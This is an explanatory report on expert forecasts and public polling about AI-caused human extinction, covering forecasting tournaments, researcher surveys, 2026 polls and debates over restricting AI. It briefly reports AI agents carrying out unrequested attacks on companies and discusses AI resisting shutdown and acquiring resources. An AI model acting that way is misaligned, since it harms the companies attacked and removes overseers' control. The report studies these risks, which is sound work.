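| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

The tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause. Their estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of about six overall and a hundred for engineered pathogens. They were much closer on the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which superforecasters put at 9% and experts at 20%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

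Months of argument moved the groups very little, even though participants could earn money by changing each other's minds. One explanation is that they failed to address each other's arguments because they had many questions to discuss and few hours for each. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with a smaller project on AI alone, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

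The participants also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 whose outcomes would bring the two sides closer. The best one they found was whether independent testers would show that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of a gap of about twenty. Over the next thousand years, though, both sides gave AI a substantial chance of doing humanity terrible harm, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics mostly thought that such AI was further off and that people would have longer to respond.

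### Who forecast better?

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the experts and the superforecasters on the tournament's short-term questions that had resolved by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025 an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

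At least on AI, this weakens the case for using the superforecasters' record as a reason to prefer their very low figure. It doesn't show that the experts' figure is right, because the institute found no clear relation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Somebody who correctly predicts how quickly AI will learn mathematics can also still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

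The institute now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, whose first results appeared in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' predictions about superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

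In spring 2026 the institute asked about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek treated these forecasts as the best available attempt to answer whether AI will kill us all. It concluded "probably not", but considered the odds worryingly high. These forecasts don't estimate the chance of extinction, however, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.

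The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the panel's experts also saw a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This is relevant to existential risk only if such a regime becomes permanent.

### Tool or agent?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with the main concepts of AI safety and their reactions to arguments for and against it. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The experts fell into two camps: those who see AI as a controllable tool, which does what its users direct and whose faults engineers can correct, and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent, which will pursue its own goals and resist correction.

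The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the safety literature. Only 21% of the sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate goals. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so it might resist shutdown even if nobody designed it to preserve itself.

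The low estimates could be a cause of ignorance rather than a result of it. A researcher who finds the idea implausible has little reason to read about it, while one who is already worried will learn the vocabulary. Field's result also leaves out well-informed sceptics. The disagreement is only partial, since 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### Why some experts put the risk near zero

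*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the French computer scientist Yann LeCun at 0% and the American computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has argued with both about the risk for years, so he knows the opposing case well.

LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He says humans have that desire because they evolved as a social species in which status helped people to reproduce, while a machine would have only the objectives its designers give it. He also thinks today's language models are a dead end because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan properly. He therefore expects human-level AI to need new designs and arrive gradually, which would give engineers time to build in limits. He compares this with the jet engine, which became extremely reliable through decades of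 engineering, without anyone solving "jet safety" in advance.

The usual reply to his point about domination is instrumental convergence. The Hugging Face incident gives that reply some support, because OpenAI's agents carried out unrequested attacks without showing any desire for power. The incident also counts against the claim that a machine will have only the objectives its designers intended. It doesn't show that such behaviour would scale up to extinction, and OpenAI did regain control.

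The jet engine comparison depends on early failures being survivable. Engineers improved aircraft by studying crashes, and most AI failures so far can be studied the same way. This method would fail if people did not survive the first serious loss of control, which is what LeCun's opponents fear. LeCun replies that no system goes from harmless to omnipotent overnight. How fast AI improves once it does AI research is therefore central to the disagreement. The forecasters have a record of underestimating AI, which is a reason for caution about scenarios in which it improves slowly.

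Superforecasters tend to give low estimates for a different reason. Many of them accept that AI could do enormous damage but think that killing every last person is exceptionally hard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that the collapse of civilisation doesn't imply extinction, because people live in scattered places, some depend little on modern infrastructure, and survivors may adapt. Something further would have to kill everyone who remained. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) responds that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable.

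The superforecasters' argument is stronger for pathogens and nuclear war than for AI, because a capable AI with a reason to find survivors in remote places might search for them, which a virus can't do.

### Reasons to distrust the numbers

Nine out of ten researchers invited to the fourth AI Impacts survey did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually worried about AI. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to the group's links with effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as an existential risk. Grace replied that she had written one of the best collections of arguments against expecting extinction from AI. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that response rates differed little between most groups of researchers. This makes a bias by seniority or country less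 likely, but the check could not measure whether people who never answered held different opinions.

The bias could also run towards optimism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are hopeful about the field's potential. Whatever the bias, about 760 published AI researchers in the fourth survey put the risk at 10% or more (51% of 1,489), and that would be true even if everyone who did not reply thought the risk was zero.

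The persuasion tournament's expert sample has a similar weakness, since 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is an extreme case. It surveyed people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject, and their mean estimate before it began was 50.5%, on a question adapted from AI Impacts. An October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews covered 103 AI researchers. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and it is unclear how Cybernews chose its respondents. Such polls can also measure support for a policy rather than the probability of extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that over half the researchers in a new survey want to slow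 or stop frontier AI.

AI Impacts gets very different dates for full automation depending on how the question is worded. Portfolio reports that in the fourth round, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042 and a 50% chance of being able to automate every occupation by 2098. If answers to two such similar questions can differ by 56 years, a difference of a few percentage points on extinction means little. In the survey's defence, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated the earlier questions almost word for word, so any distortion from the wording should affect every year about equally, which makes the trend more trustworthy than any single year's figure.

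Researchers who describe their worries in their own words seldom mention extinction. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, behind malicious use (11%) and misinformation (9%). RAI UK presents this as correcting media hype, but the result is compatible with the other survey, which estimated probability rather than worry.

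"Catastrophe" can also mean much less than extinction. The 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. The study counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina alone caused more damage than that. Research organisations can misreport forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave a rapid-progress scenario a 23% probability. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would later say this scenario best matched reality, and the institute corrected its report after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

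Nobody can check a forecaster's record on human extinction. In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this makes the estimates too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from an asteroid. For extinction by AI there are no past cases and no accepted theory, so they consider the estimates to be feelings expressed as numbers. Hinton partly agrees. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it.

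The objection is a good reason to ignore the difference between 5% and 8%, but a weaker reason to ignore the estimates altogether, because a government that permits a technology is treating its risk as tolerable even if it never estimates it. A reader commenting on Hanania makes a related point, that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would call for much the same response. But serious people have given estimates of both 0.01% and 20%, and those might call for different responses.

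### The individual estimates of 2026

After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, individual estimates from inside the AI companies reached a wide audience. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

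These three figures can't be compared directly. Williams assumes that governments do nothing, whereas someone giving a low estimate may assume, without saying so, that they will act. Irving's estimate has no deadline, an omission that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes as common. Differences in time frame also explain why lists of experts often show Hinton at about 50%, although he accepted a figure of 10% on the BBC, where his answer covered only ten years.

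Estimates also lose detail when they are retold. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the 10% estimate to several Anthropic researchers and applies it to "this decade". The article itself gives it as Hubinger's own estimate for the next decade, which ends in 2036.

These individuals do not represent the staff of their companies either. Irving's estimate comes from a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented.

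### Has expert opinion shifted?

The two latest AI Impacts survey rounds are the fairest to compare because they used the same six venues and the same general question. The mean estimate rose from 16.2% to 18.3% and the median from 5% to 10%. The increase is probably real but small, though the fall in the response rate from 15% to 10% could have produced some or all of it.

Researchers' expectations about timing have changed much more than their estimates of disaster, which have risen only a little. In 2016 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061, and by late 2024 that date had moved to 2042. The largest shift came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, although AI Impacts also widened its sample that year from two conferences to six venues.

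Most of the larger differences between estimates come from asking different people. The Oxford conference's 19% in 2008 and the tournament experts' 6% in 2022 came from different groups, so they don't show that fear of extinction fell by two thirds. AI safety specialists were also giving high estimates more than a year before ChatGPT. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people working on long-term AI risk, and the 44 who replied gave medians of 20% and 30% for two descriptions of an existential catastrophe (*Existential risk from AI survey results*). Of the insiders who spoke out in 2026, Irving and Williams gave higher figures, while Hubinger and Nanda said only that the risk was 10% or more. High estimates from these specialists are therefore weak evidence that the field as a whole has changed its mind.

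All the answers in the fourth AI Impacts survey date from December 2024, 19 months before the Hugging Face incident. The events of 2026 could have changed many experts' minds, and a fifth round at the same six venues would be the best way to find out.

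## What the public believes and how much it matters to them

In Britain, 75% of adults in one poll were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but in another only 9% mentioned AI when listing likely causes of extinction. Both figures can be accurate, because people may accept a danger when a pollster raises it even if they had never thought of it themselves. Even among Americans who think AI is likely to wipe out humanity, most don't include AI in the two issues that matter most to them.

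### Nuclear war and the end of humanity

In 1955, the year of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, only 27% of Americans agreed that an all-out war with atomic or hydrogen bombs would destroy mankind. *The Public Mood*, a 1984 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble, compares that figure with their own survey, in which 89% thought an all-out nuclear war would completely destroy both the United States and the Soviet Union, and 83% agreed that nobody could be certain life on Earth would continue afterwards. Some of the rise may come from the different wording, which the later polls on AI show can matter a great deal. In the 1984 survey, 38% of respondents, and half of those under 30, also expected an all-out nuclear war within ten years.

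The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the surveys of the time in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987) and found that the typical American thought a nuclear war would be devastating and supported a freeze on weapons, but seldom worried about it and did nothing to prevent it. The gap between recognising a risk and making it a priority is therefore older than the debate about AI.

For *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015), Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley surveyed about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia about the risk of extinction from any cause. Of these, 24% put the chance of humans being wiped out within 100 years at 50% or more, and 54% said the same about the end of "our way of life". A 50% risk is well above the median of any expert group that has answered a similar question. About half also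 agreed that the world's future looks grim, so people have to concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. Someone who reacts that way could expect a disaster without asking politicians to do anything about it.

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 18% of Americans, and 30% of adults under 30, thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years. These answers are hard to take literally, because people who really believed this would presumably not be saving for retirement.

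### Concern about AI since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 (two surveys) | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The first survey reached 20,810 adults within weeks of the open letter that called for a six-month pause. Concern later fell ten points to a low of 36%, reported by MarketingProfs, then recovered to 43% in YouGov (2025). YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adults and found 18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, so after three years of warnings Americans were about as concerned as they had been at the start. The later surveys with published sample sizes had around 1,100 respondents each, so a change of two or three points may be chance, but the ten-point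 fall and the recovery are too large for that.

Opinion on AI in general moved in a similar way. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The similarity suggests that answers about extinction partly reflect how people feel about AI as a whole, including its effect on jobs and daily life. A longer series from Pew Research Center (2026) suggests that American opinion shifted in 2023. In December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The share was 52% in August 2023 and again in June 2026. In Australia, however, the share who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

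The American figures for April 2026 predate the Hugging Face incident and the resignations and essays of September. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Unless concern fell sharply among moderates, the national figure must now be above its 2023 level, with almost all of the increase coming from liberals. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, which may have kept conservatives from responding to them, though nobody has tested this.

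The 2023 survey also found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% vs. 30%). People who often used AI tools were more concerned than people who never did (63% vs. 37%), so unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't explain their concern. MarketingProfs reported that in late 2024 concern was also higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI.

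### The polls of autumn 2026

On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned, 35% somewhat). This is much higher than YouGov's 45% in April. The September warnings and the different wording may each explain part of the gap. Quinnipiac asked about future systems that *could potentially threaten* survival, and it takes less conviction to be concerned about that than about AI actually ending the human race.

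In an online poll for Politico on 13–15 September, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% answered "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", a total of 63%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* presented that total as a measure of fear, but the question was about the size of the risk, and a calm person who puts it at 5% could reasonably call it moderate. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk, by 70% to 60%. This party gap was smaller than the ideological gap in YouGov's survey.

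In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans about several possible consequences of AI's growth. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. More people saw a high risk of each of the other dangers listed, from growing inequality (54%) to AI hacking into secure computer systems (73%). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% to 24%).

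The headline figures from these polls range from 33% to 73%, but the shares giving the strongest answers are much closer together. In Quinnipiac's poll 38% were very concerned, in Politico's 37% called the risk almost certain or significant, and in the ABC poll 33% called it high. This suggests that a third or slightly more of American adults hold a strong view, and a large group of others will express mild concern if the question prompts them to. YouGov's April figure of 18% "very concerned" is well below these figures. Its question was more demanding and the survey came before the summer, but we can't tell which mattered more.

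People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, asked about each danger separately and found the same order. Most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Either fear could be about crime or war, so neither result measures belief in extinction.

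About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity sincerely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

**Britain.** On 10 September, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The answers separate people who dismiss the idea from people who don't, but they can't show how likely the second group thinks it is, since someone who puts the chance at 1% might well call it realistic. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported the same month that concern about AI in general was growing.

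**Russia.** The polling firm Russian Field and the popular science site Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online on 3–6 November, asking whether fears that AI's further development could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reports that 18% called the fears definitely justified, 41% rather justified and 31% exaggerated. (The newspaper gives the total for "justified" as "more than 60%", but 18% and 41% add up to 59%.) Older Russians were the most worried, the reverse of the American pattern. Among those over 60, 68% called the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. However, a person can expect humans to lose control of AI without expecting them to die.

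Pollsters have asked about extinction mostly in rich Western countries, so nobody can say with confidence how widely the risk is recognised in Asia, Africa and Latin America, where most people live. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducted in 142 countries in 2019 for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, asked a milder question, whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. Nearly half of respondents in Latin America expected mostly harm, against only about a tenth in East Asia. The poll predates ChatGPT, but this regional difference is still a reason not to assume that American figures describe the world.

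### How the question changes the answer

| Type of question | Where and when | Answer for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI could eventually threaten humanity | Britain, 1,287 adults | 75% concerned |
| Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | United States, April 2026 | 45% concerned |
| Likelihood that AI will end humanity | United States, April 2023 | 44% at least somewhat likely |
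| Choose up to three likely causes from a list | United States, August 2025 | 16% chose AI |
| Name three likely causes, with no list | Britain, summer 2024 | 9% named AI |

The same person could give all of these answers. Suppose a man thinks AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction, and that nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are each more dangerous. He can truthfully say that he is somewhat concerned about AI and that it is unlikely to cause extinction. If asked to name only three causes, he would leave AI out. He would be counted in the 75% but not the 9%.

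The highest figure in the table comes from a YouGov survey in which 29% of Britons were very concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* reports a much lower figure for what sounds like the same belief. In that British survey, by Censuswide, only 19% of 2,000 adults considered AI a "threat to humanity". The most likely explanation is that YouGov asked everyone about the threat directly, while Censuswide's respondents picked it from among other worries.

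#### Concern and likelihood

It is easy for a survey respondent to say they are "somewhat concerned" about a threat. In YouGov's survey of 1,000 Americans in April 2023, 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of extinction, only 2% chose aliens. The drop was much smaller for nuclear weapons, with 66% concerned in the first survey and 55% choosing nuclear war in the second. AI fell from 46% to 16%. The surveys were more than two years apart and a limit of three choices lowers every figure, but the comparison suggests that most concern about AI is less firm than concern about nuclear war and much firmer than concern about aliens.

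People can also think a threat is likely without being concerned about it. In the 2023 survey, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Presumably some people would welcome such an act or see no point in worrying about it. For AI, the two percentages were almost equal.

YouGov ran that survey partly to check its own method. Critics had complained that the first poll led respondents by asking about superhuman AI and quoting the pause letter's "profound risks" before it asked about extinction. So YouGov removed the question about superhuman AI and moved the one about the pause after the one about extinction. It also added eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The result was again 46%, so the order of the questions evidently made little difference,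 at least in April 2023.

Naming a cause seems to matter more. In the same survey, only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race from *any* cause, fewer than were concerned about AI causing it. This is inconsistent, since any cause includes AI. YouGov got a similar result in February 2026, when 41% of 2,177 Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 45% for AI a month later. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but both are in the same direction, and AI researchers were inconsistent in the same way when AI Impacts asked them about loss of control.

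#### Lists and open questions

When people choose from a list of dangers, AI ranks low. In an American poll in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% AI. In several Western countries, YouGov found that 9% to 16% of people chose AI and 53% to 65% chose nuclear war.

Few people mention AI when asked to name extinction risks without a list to choose from. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, asked 1,452 British adults in July and August 2024 to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". Climate change was the most common answer (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). Only 9% mentioned AI, about as many as mentioned natural disasters. The Existential Risk Observatory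 had earlier asked a similar question and found that 7% of respondents in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands mentioned AI.

When YouGov gave Britons a list of causes in 2023, 17% chose AI, almost double the share who named it in answer to the open question. Most other causes, including climate change at 38%, did worse on the list than on the open question, mainly because people picked about two causes from the list on average, while nearly everyone answering the open question gave three. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for AI's unusual result. People may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, but then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but fear looking silly until they see it on a list. If the second explanation is right, the open question understates belief, and the gap should shrink as more scientists and politicians express the same belief publicly. The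 British survey predates the warnings of 2026, so repeating it would be a cheap way to test this.

Questions that give people three choices also distort comparisons between parties. In August 2025 Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose AI (18% against 12%), which seems to contradict the later polls. But 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, which left them fewer for other risks, compared with 12% of Republicans. Rethink Priorities suspects the same effect in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform were the most likely to name AI and among the less likely to name climate change.

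#### Percentages from the public

The public's numerical estimates are high, but probably of little value. In June 2023, 2,407 American adults estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 in a survey by Rethink Priorities. From their answers, Rethink Priorities (2023) estimates a mean of 26% and a median of 15% for the whole population. That median is three times the 5% that AI researchers gave the same year, though the researchers were answering a broader question.

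But the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of the population would have said exactly zero. In a survey two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had offered words instead of numbers, and an estimated 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely". Public opinion can't have changed that much in two months, so many people must be willing to write down 5% or 10% for something they would describe as not at all likely, perhaps because a small percentage feels like a polite way of saying no. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not understand what the different percentages imply.

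### Why so few people make it a priority

The clearest measurement of the gap between what voters believe about AI and how much it matters to them comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In the poll, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents said extinction was likely but didn't list AI.

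Since 27% of voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 25% think so but didn't list AI as a top issue, only about 2% both expect extinction and listed AI. That is about 7% of those who expect extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, the share who listed AI was between 5% and 6%. Voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were therefore hardly more likely than others to call it a top issue, although with rounding the true share among them could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Many of those who did list AI may have been thinking about jobs.

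"Don't care" overstates it, since a voter who ranks AI third also falls outside the top two, but the gap is still enormous. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that people see alarming possibilities in the abstract, but the danger stays theoretical until it affects their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most contact with AI. Jain also compares AI with abortion, because polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* showed that ending it was unpopular, but not how badly doing so would hurt the Republicans.

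YouGov's April 2026 survey supports this explanation. While 61% of Americans thought AI would affect society a lot, only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Similarly, 46% expected the effects on society to be negative, compared with 28% for the effects on themselves. People can easily leave a danger to others when they expect it to affect society more than themselves.

Helplessness may contribute too. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that his main concern was losing his job. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which machines kill nearly everyone, and said he could do nothing to control where AI would end up. He is only one person, but polls find the same order of priorities.

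The gap also depends on how pollsters measure priority. In the same Associated Press story, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In June 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Respondents didn't have to choose between priorities in either case. They could rate both control of AI and protection of workers as very important, and almost equal numbers did so for each. Politicians have limited time and money, so the top-two question is a better guide to which issues voters will punish them for neglecting.

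#### The November elections

The November 2026 congressional elections came after the Hugging Face incident and the September warnings, so they might have shown whether the danger now seemed less theoretical to voters. Before the vote, Politico interpreted its poll as a sign of "an emerging tech-skeptical realignment of American politics". The Associated Press reported that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races.

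However, data centres are a poor test of concern about extinction, because people object to them over electricity prices and local water supplies. A candidate who won by opposing one would have shown that AI can decide votes, but not that concern about extinction can. The autumn polls measured concern and perceived risk, but not how AI ranks among national issues. The 6% from June is therefore the most direct evidence on priority, though it may well be out of date, and only asking the same question again would show by how much.

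### What experiments show

Part of the explanation may be that most people don't regard extinction as a special kind of disaster. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with about 2,500 participants in Britain and the United States. They described three outcomes, much as Derek Parfit had done:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity
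- a catastrophe that kills everyone

Nearly everybody ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or the one between 80% dead and extinction. Only about a quarter of participants agreed with Parfit that it was the second.

Participants answered differently when the scenario changed. Nearly half found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, apparently because they paid more attention to the loss of the species when no human beings were killed. A large majority found extinction uniquely bad when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future. Participants therefore seem to accept Parfit's reasoning when prompted, but they don't usually reach it on their own because they focus on the immediate deaths.

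Someone who judges a catastrophe by its immediate death toll will see extinction as somewhat worse than a terrible pandemic but less likely, and so has no reason to give it priority over more familiar dangers. Campaigners who expect the word "extinction" to persuade people by itself will be disappointed. However, the experiment measured moral judgements about invented cases, not how people vote.

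#### Do extinction warnings crowd out other harms?

Some researchers who work on present-day problems, such as biased algorithms, say that warnings of extinction distract the public from them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more throughout.

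The polls of 2026 are consistent with this. In YouGov's April survey, 63% of respondents were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 18% about the end of the human race. In October, after weeks of publicity about the risk, extinction still came last on the ABC poll's list. The distraction argument has little support as a claim about public opinion, although a few headlines in an experiment can't reproduce months of news coverage. The argument may still apply to politicians, whose time could be more limited than the public's capacity for worry.

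#### Do they mobilise anyone?

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that studies how the public responds to AI, claims that extinction messages fail to mobilise people. Evidence from the history of nuclear weapons is mixed. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans before and after the film *The Day After* aired in 1983, and found that it hardly changed their opinions, despite its huge audience. Yet about a million people had gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand nuclear disarmament. They were protesting against weapons that already existed, and the freeze campaign gave them a short, simple demand.

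Studying people who come to hear about the danger doesn't help much in understanding the wider public, because most people who don't think about extinction don't come. Before anybody had spoken at the 2026 Harvard event, the audience's mean estimate was already almost twice the 26% that Rethink Priorities estimated for the American public in 2023 on a somewhat narrower question.

The events of 2026 are a better test, and they count against the strong form of the foundation's claim. Concern among American liberals rose 19 points, and there is also some evidence that people changed their behaviour. In September the pollster Opinium found that almost one in four Britons had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Among those aged 18 to 34 it was about a third.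 The great majority of them had cut down rather than stopped. People are also unreliable judges of why they changed a habit, and usage figures from the AI companies would be more convincing than a survey.

Using a chatbot less is a private decision, but the foundation's claim is about mobilising people, which has to mean joining, donating, protesting or voting. Nobody has shown that extinction warnings led large numbers of people to do any of these in 2026. It is also hard to say how much the warnings themselves achieved, because they arrived together with news that AI agents had attacked real companies, the kind of concrete event that Jain and Yank-Jacobs expected to move opinion. If the attacks caused most of the concern, the warnings of 2023 may have had no lasting effect because nothing comparable had happened yet.

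## The case for restricting technology

People who want to restrict a dangerous technology may want to ban one product and let the rest of the field continue, or to give up the whole field, including its harmless work. An argument that justifies banning a product may be too weak to justify giving up the field.

### Forms of restriction

| Form | What it stops | Example | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
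| Relinquishment | Research in a whole field | Bill Joy's proposal of 2000 | Probably never |
| Moratorium | A stated kind of work | The pause on some genetic engineering in 1974–75 | At a set time, or when a condition holds |
| Ban on one product | Making one thing | Laws against cloning babies | Usually never |
| Cap on scale | Work above a stated size | A limit on the computing power used to train an AI | When the parties raise the cap |
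| Differential technological development | Nothing outright | Moving computing power from AI capabilities to AI safety | When the protection is good enough |

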